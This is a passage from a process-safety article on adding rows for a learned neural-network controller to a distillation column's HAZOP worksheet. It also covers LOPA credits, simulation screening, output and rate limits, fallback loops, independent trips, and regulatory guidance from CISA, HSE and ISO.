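The 5% alarm is quiet, but it doesn't sound until flooding begins. Averaging allows a much lower limit but delays detection by a few minutes. Differences in a real column would probably last longer than a minute, so averaging would help less than it does here. A learned controller that saves steam by running the column in a new way would also differ constantly from an old reference.

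Software can also act on the monitor's result by switching to ordinary loops where they exist, without waiting for someone to notice the alarm. LOPA would still limit the credit given to the monitor. If it reads the same faulty temperature sensor as the learned controller, it gets no credit. If it has its own sensors and hardware but is part of the BPCS, it can count as the one BPCS protection that IEC 61511 allows when the BPCS is the cause. An operator alarm would then also count only if it ran outside the BPCS.

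## How can a review team record a learned controller as a cause?

A team can record a learned controller in the ordinary HAZOP worksheet by naming the controller as the cause, keeping the usual row for each flow, and adding a row only where a wrong output would change a decision about safeguards. The column in the running example needs three extra rows. The rows and the screening procedure below are suggestions, not an established method.

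### The six usual rows

Suppose the column takes 100 m³ of feed an hour, so its normal reflux is 271 m³ an hour and its normal boilup, measured as liquid, is 321 m³ an hour. The learned controller sets both valves directly, and each valve can deliver from zero to 120% of its normal flow. The reflux drum and the base of the column, which supplies the reboiler, each hold 20 m³. As before, flooding starts when steam is 5% above normal. All the figures except the flow ratios are invented, and the times come from a flow balance that ignores the liquid on the trays.

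| Cause | Consequence if no safeguard acts | Safeguards the team lists | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux high | Drum empties in about 5 hours | Separate low-level alarm on the drum | None |
| Reflux low | Base empties in 5 minutes, exposing the heater tubes | SIS shuts off the steam on low level | None |
| Reflux frozen | Off-specification product when the feed changes | Controller adjusts the steam | None |
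| Steam high | Column floods | High-temperature alarm on the lower tray; operator cuts the steam | None |
| Steam low | Drum empties in 4 minutes, damaging the reflux pump | Low-level alarm on the drum | Add an SIS trip that stops the pump |
| Steam frozen | Off-specification product when the feed changes | Controller adjusts the reflux | None |

When reflux stops, the base receives only the 100 m³ of feed an hour, but the steam still boils off 321, so the 20 m³ lasts just over five minutes. When steam stops, no vapour reaches the condenser and the pump empties the drum in about four minutes, too quickly for an operator to respond to an alarm. (A real team would also have to cover overpressure.)

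The frozen rows rely on the controller to correct one flow when the other sticks, which is reasonable if a valve has jammed. If the controller itself has stopped updating, both flows freeze, so the team should delete that safeguard.

### Rows for the shared controller

The next table adds the joint moves, cycling and wrong-direction action. Its last column shows whether each row changes a safeguard decision or only repeats one the team has already made.

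| Added cause | Consequence if no safeguard acts | Safeguards that remain independent | Action | Changes a safeguard decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux high, steam low | Drum empties in just under 4 minutes | New pump trip | None | No, repeats "steam low" |
| Reflux low, steam high | Base empties in 4 minutes | SIS low-level trip | None | No, repeats "reflux low" |
| Both low | Feed leaves with the bottom product | Laboratory analysis | None | No, a quality problem |
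| Both frozen, then the feed stops | Base empties in 24 minutes | SIS low-level trip | None | No, repeats "reflux low" |
| Both high | Column floods while temperatures look normal | None of those already listed | Add an SIS trip on the pressure drop across the trays | Yes |
| Both flows cycle | Column floods and recovers repeatedly | Pressure-drop trip | Simulate several cycle times; add an alarm on repeated reversals; limit restarts | Yes |
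| Steam moves the wrong way after an upset | Column floods, or the drum empties | Pressure-drop and pump trips; operator in manual | Remove "adjust the setpoint" from the operator's response | Yes |

"Both high" matters because the temperature alarm that the team credited for "steam high" doesn't protect against it. A 5% increase in steam alone warms the lower tray by about 5.5 °C, based on the linear gains and the earlier assumption that a tray warms by 1 °C for each unit of light component it loses. If reflux also rises by 5%, the tray warms by only 0.07 °C, so no useful temperature alarm would sound before flooding begins. A LOPA that credited the alarm would estimate 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 floods a year from this cause, but the correct figure without the new trip is 0.1.

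Cycling changes how often the plant needs its safety system. HSE treats a safety system as "low demand" only if it has to act no more than once a year, and tells designers to make sure control failures don't place more demands on it than planned. A controller that floods the column every day until someone finds the fault exceeds that limit within two days. The restart limit in the action column could be a rule that nobody restarts the column after a second trip until an engineer has explained both trips.

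A wrong-way controller moves the valves to the same positions as "steam high" or "steam low", so the trips listed in those rows still work. Its own row is useful mainly for correcting the operator's instructions, because changing the setpoint would make matters worse.

The wording of the cause also matters, because "Steam valve fails open" suggests one broken valve and a healthy reflux loop. If the team instead writes "Column controller, version 4, raises reflux and steam together", a later reader knows that the reflux flow is suspect too and which version the team had in mind. If the two valves are in different nodes, the row belongs in the node where the harm occurs, with a cross-reference in the other.

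### How to keep the list short

Four of the seven added rows turned out to be unnecessary. A controller with ten outputs would produce far too many combinations for a meeting, so an engineer should remove the repeats beforehand:

1. List every output the network sets, using the control software rather than the piping and instrumentation diagram, and include valves in other nodes. Add the outputs of any other controller trained on the same simulator.
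2. For each serious consequence already on the worksheet, note how quickly the worst single output causes it and which safeguards the team has credited.
3. In a dynamic simulation, disconnect the learned controller. Drive its outputs to their limits in combination, to random middle positions, and back and forth at several periods. Repeat this from startup and low-feed conditions.
4. Reconnect the controller. Bias one sensor at a time, apply the upsets on the worksheet, and change one setpoint at a time to check the direction of the response.
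5. Carry a case forward only if it causes a new kind of harm, leaves too little time for a credited safeguard, or keeps that safeguard from detecting the problem. Keep the worst such case for each consequence.

Speed and size alone are not enough for the last step. "Both high" may flood the column no faster than "steam high", so a program that ranks cases by time to flooding could discard the "both high" case.

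The ten outputs have 59,048 abnormal combinations of low, normal and high. If each simulation takes five seconds, one computer needs about 82 hours to run them all, and ten computers could finish overnight. The team would see only the few cases left after this screening.

All of this depends on the simulator. The distillation model of Skogestad and Morari, for example, cannot simulate flooding, so an engineer who screened the cases on it would drop "both high", the only joint move that mattered. As a simple precaution, the team can first check that the simulator reproduces every serious consequence they have already recorded for a single output.

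The results with the controller disconnected still hold after retraining, but engineers have to repeat the connected tests for each new version. The connected tests may also have to wait until after the HAZOP, because the network may not exist yet. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, notes that a HAZOP typically takes place at the end of front-end engineering, when much of the detailed design is still to come. He also warns that uncontrolled changes after a HAZOP make its results for the affected areas meaningless. The worksheet should therefore include an action, with a named person responsible, to run the connected tests before anyone installs a new version.

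### Output and rate limits

Engineers can make the conventional entries more accurate by restricting a network's output. The simplest restriction is a limit that the control system enforces outside the network. The table shows the effect of holding both flows within 10% of normal.

| Controller error | With the full valve range | With limits of plus and minus 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Reflux low | Base empties in 5 minutes | Base does not empty |
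| Steam low | Drum empties in 4 minutes | Drum does not empty |
| Reflux low, steam high | Base empties in 4 minutes | Base empties in about 2 hours |
| Reflux high, steam low | Drum empties in just under 4 minutes | Drum empties in about 2 hours |
| Both high | Column floods | Column floods |

The limits give operators much more time, but they also change which rows matter. The opposite joint moves only repeated the single-flow rows when the full valve range was available, but under the limits they are the only controller errors that empty a vessel while feed is still arriving. A team that had dropped them would need to restore them, along with the row in which both flows freeze and the feed then stops, which the limits do not prevent. The team would also have to keep the original rows for the valves, because a jammed valve can exceed a software limit. To prevent flooding, the upper limit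 on steam would have to be below 5%.

A rate limit restricts how fast an output moves. If the limit is 1% of normal flow a minute, a valve that reverses direction every five minutes can swing by at most plus and minus 2.5%. A valve that reverses every 20 minutes can still swing by the full 10%, so the limit gives no protection against slow cycling. The limit also slows correct moves. If the column suddenly needs 10% less steam, the controller takes ten minutes to deliver the change, and such a delay can itself make a loop cycle.

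### A fallback controller

A plant can keep a simpler controller, such as a pair of PI loops, ready to take over. This helps if the network has stopped, or if an upset has taken the process outside the network's training data. The backup does nothing until a person or a monitor detects the fault and switches to it.

A fallback can make a sensor fault worse. When the lower temperature sensor read 2 °C too low in the earlier example, the learned controller raised steam by 3.4%, but two PI loops would in theory have raised both flows by more than 60%. Switching to them would flood a column that might otherwise have stayed just below the flooding point. The fallback needs different sensors, or at least a check on the ones it shares with the learned controller.

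The fallback also needs regular use. If its loops develop a hidden fault 0.1 times a year on average and nobody has run them for four years, there is a 33% chance that they are already faulty when the plant needs them. With a test every month, the chance is never more than about 0.8%. The tests should include taking over from the bad states on the worksheet, such as both flows high, because a controller that works from a normal state may not recover the column from a bad one.

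Running the fallback on a second computer of the same type gives limited protection, because the same fault can disable both computers. HSE calls redundant control processors that are not diverse "extremely vulnerable to common mode failure".

### Checks on the inputs

HSE describes logic that monitors sensor signals for stuck or out-of-range values and responds by sounding an alarm, tripping the plant or disabling the faulty sensor. These checks would catch a dead transmitter but not the temperature reading that is 2 °C low, because that reading is still in range and changing.

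A check on whether the readings move together as usual can do better. On this column, the upper tray normally moves about 0.8 °C for each degree at the lower tray. If the lower reading drops by 2 °C and the upper one doesn't change, the upper reading is 1.6 °C from its expected value, which would trigger an alarm set at 1 °C. The alarm would still sound after the controller had responded, when that difference would be about 1.5 °C. Some real upsets would also break the pattern, so the alarm would sometimes be false.

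Mass balances can check levels in a similar way. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Artificial Intelligence in Process Control*, a model that compared the level indicators at Texas City with the actual inventory could have detected the discrepancy before the 2005 explosion, at minimal cost. This is plausible, but the model would have needed accurate flow meters and someone willing to act on the result.

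Engineers should also compare each input with its range in the training data. A feed temperature of 45 °C can be a valid reading, but the network in the earlier example had trained only on feeds at 60 to 80 °C. A training-range check would flag the cold feed before the column cooled. It would miss a new combination of readings that are each within range, and it cannot detect a fouled reboiler if every reading stays within range.

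### A safety system with its own sensors

An SIS that shares no sensors with the learned controller gives the broadest protection, because it works however the controller fails. HSE suggests comparing the protection system's measurement with the control system's, which would also reveal a drifting sensor. This is safe as long as the protection system's reading is not also fed to the controller as an input. Engineers may want to add it, since extra measurements often improve a model, but then a single bad sensor could both cause the controller to act wrongly and disable the trip meant to stop it.

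An SIS protects only against the conditions it measures. The column's original SIS measured the level in the base, so it would not have prevented flooding. An SIS's action can also cause a deviation that belongs in another row of the worksheet. When the column's SIS shuts off the steam to protect the heater tubes, the reflux pump keeps running, and the drum empties in four minutes unless the new pump trip also works. An SIS also does not prevent off-specification product or metal fatigue.

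### What official guidance says

The most direct official advice on AI in plant control is the voluntary *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published the principles in December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

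The agencies advise caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice. They want every process that uses AI to be able to return to traditional automation or manual operation, with thresholds that trigger the change when the AI's performance or safety drops too low. They also say adding AI to a plant "inevitably generates new failure states", and operators should include these in their functional safety procedures, along with ways to bypass or replace the AI. This supports adding rows to the worksheet, but CISA leaves each plant to identify the new failure states.

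CISA advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, but this is hard to apply to a column. If a learned controller updated its outputs once a minute, a person would have to approve 1,440 moves a day and would probably stop reading them. CISA also suggests safety thresholds that create points for human intervention, which is more practical. For instance, the controller could move its outputs freely within 3% of normal and need approval to go further.

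CISA also wants vendors to tell customers if they discover that an AI system can take inappropriate action. These notices could help with the shortage of incident records for learned controllers, but only if companies require them in their contracts.

In its technical guidance on control systems, HSE says that companies should treat a learning system in direct control of a process as "novel" and provide an adequate assessment of the risks. It refers them to a 1996 memorandum for details. In its regulatory plans, HSE says that existing law already requires a risk assessment wherever AI affects health and safety at work. It hopes that AI risk will eventually stop being novel and that companies will manage it like any other risk. Its plans for 2026/27 include new guidance on how the law applies to AI. HSE has also studied AI in process safety at major-hazard sites, with support from the UK's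 AI Security Institute.

In *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, HSE scientists Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) collected 247 uses of AI in 14 sectors, including equipment and process control. They give a parallel safety system as an example of a control measure. The survey can't show how common learned controllers are, because they recruited respondents mainly through LinkedIn, and many knew little about the technology.

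International standards are still developing. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers the arrangement on the column, in which conventional safety functions protect equipment that AI controls. A newer specification with the same title will include a part with application examples, but that part was still a committee draft in April 2026. That month, the journal review *Artificial intelligence in process safety* (2026) listed integration with IEC 61511 as a priority for future research.

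### Guide words made for AI

Some researchers would change the HAZOP method itself. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) proposes new guide words, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence", "drift" and "generalisation failure". In the paper's example, a self-driving vehicle carries parts around a factory. In one row for "drift", the vehicle's performance degrades and its movements become erratic. Chambers works for HSE, but the proposal is not HSE policy.

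These words would prompt useful questions about the column. "Generalisation failure" would lead the team to consider the cold feed, and "drift" the fouled reboiler. But these words describe why an output is wrong, whereas ordinary guide words describe what happens to the process, and several of the new words would lead to the same two wrong flows. The team would save time by going through them once for each controller, with the people who trained it, instead of repeating them at every node.

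Chambers also adapts LOPA, using an example that shows how easily a team can count too many protections. In the example, a navigation error occurs 0.1 times a year, and the target is 0.00001 collisions a year.

| Protection | Chance of failure in the example | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Software that detects anomalies | 0.1 | It may have trained on similar data to the navigation AI |
| Operator's remote override | 0.1 | Fatigue or a slow response |
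| Second collision-avoidance system with different sensors | 0.01 | None; it uses different methods |
| Hard-wired emergency stop | 0.1 | It also needs an operator |

Multiplying everything gives 0.000001 collisions a year, a tenth of the target. Chambers records the doubt about the training data but still includes the credit. Under the usual LOPA rules, the anomaly software gets no credit and the operator counts only once, so the result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001, ten times the target.

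*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes HILLS, an earlier method that also covers the network's internal layers. HILLS applies HAZOP separately to those layers, to the whole system, and to the steps used to develop the learned component. Nodes can be steps such as "data collection" or "labelling", and "less" can mean too little data instead of too little flow. It adds guide words including "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed", which refers to an attack.

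Applying the guideword "less" to data collection would reveal that the column controller's training included few cold nights. A HAZOP team would still have to work out how that affects the steam. Qi and colleagues try to link causes across the levels with a network of probabilities, but consider its practical use an open challenge.

The HILLS paper demonstrates the method on an autonomous underwater vehicle that has to find a dock, not on a process plant. The demonstration covers only the part that recognises objects, although the project also used reinforcement learning to plan the vehicle's motion, which is closer to what a column controller does. It doesn't show whether HILLS finds more hazards than an ordinary HAZOP would. The paper does offer a sensible stopping rule, which is that the team need not examine the network's internals if it can deal with every hazard at a higher level. On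 the column, one such higher-level measure is a trip that works whatever the network does.

### The cost of extra rows

Every extra row uses some of the team's attention. Feltoe describes "analysis fatigue", which, much like tiredness, makes people stop responding and think less laterally. He recommends starting at 8 a.m., finishing at 3 p.m., and taking a break every hour after the first session. In his experience, HAZOPs most often fail because they are given too little time or because the design review beforehand was poor or missing.

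At five minutes a row, the seven added rows for the column take 35 minutes, and the three that remain after screening take 15. For a plant with 20 similar controllers, screening cuts the review time from nearly 12 hours to five, or from about two of Feltoe's days to less than one. The screening also takes engineers' time, but they can do it without eight people in the room.

Feltoe lets teams skip functionally identical equipment, such as identical tanks. Two identical columns with the same network could similarly share one set of worksheet rows. The team should still ask what happens if both columns go wrong at once, because a cold night could expose the same flaw in both, and they may share a steam supply or a relief system.

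Feltoe also allows a team to agree at the outset that certain failures are too unlikely to consider. A joint error by one controller should not be among them, because a single fault can cause it. If the remaining rows don't fit into the time available, he advises studying the most important systems properly, recording what the team has not covered, and scheduling another session.
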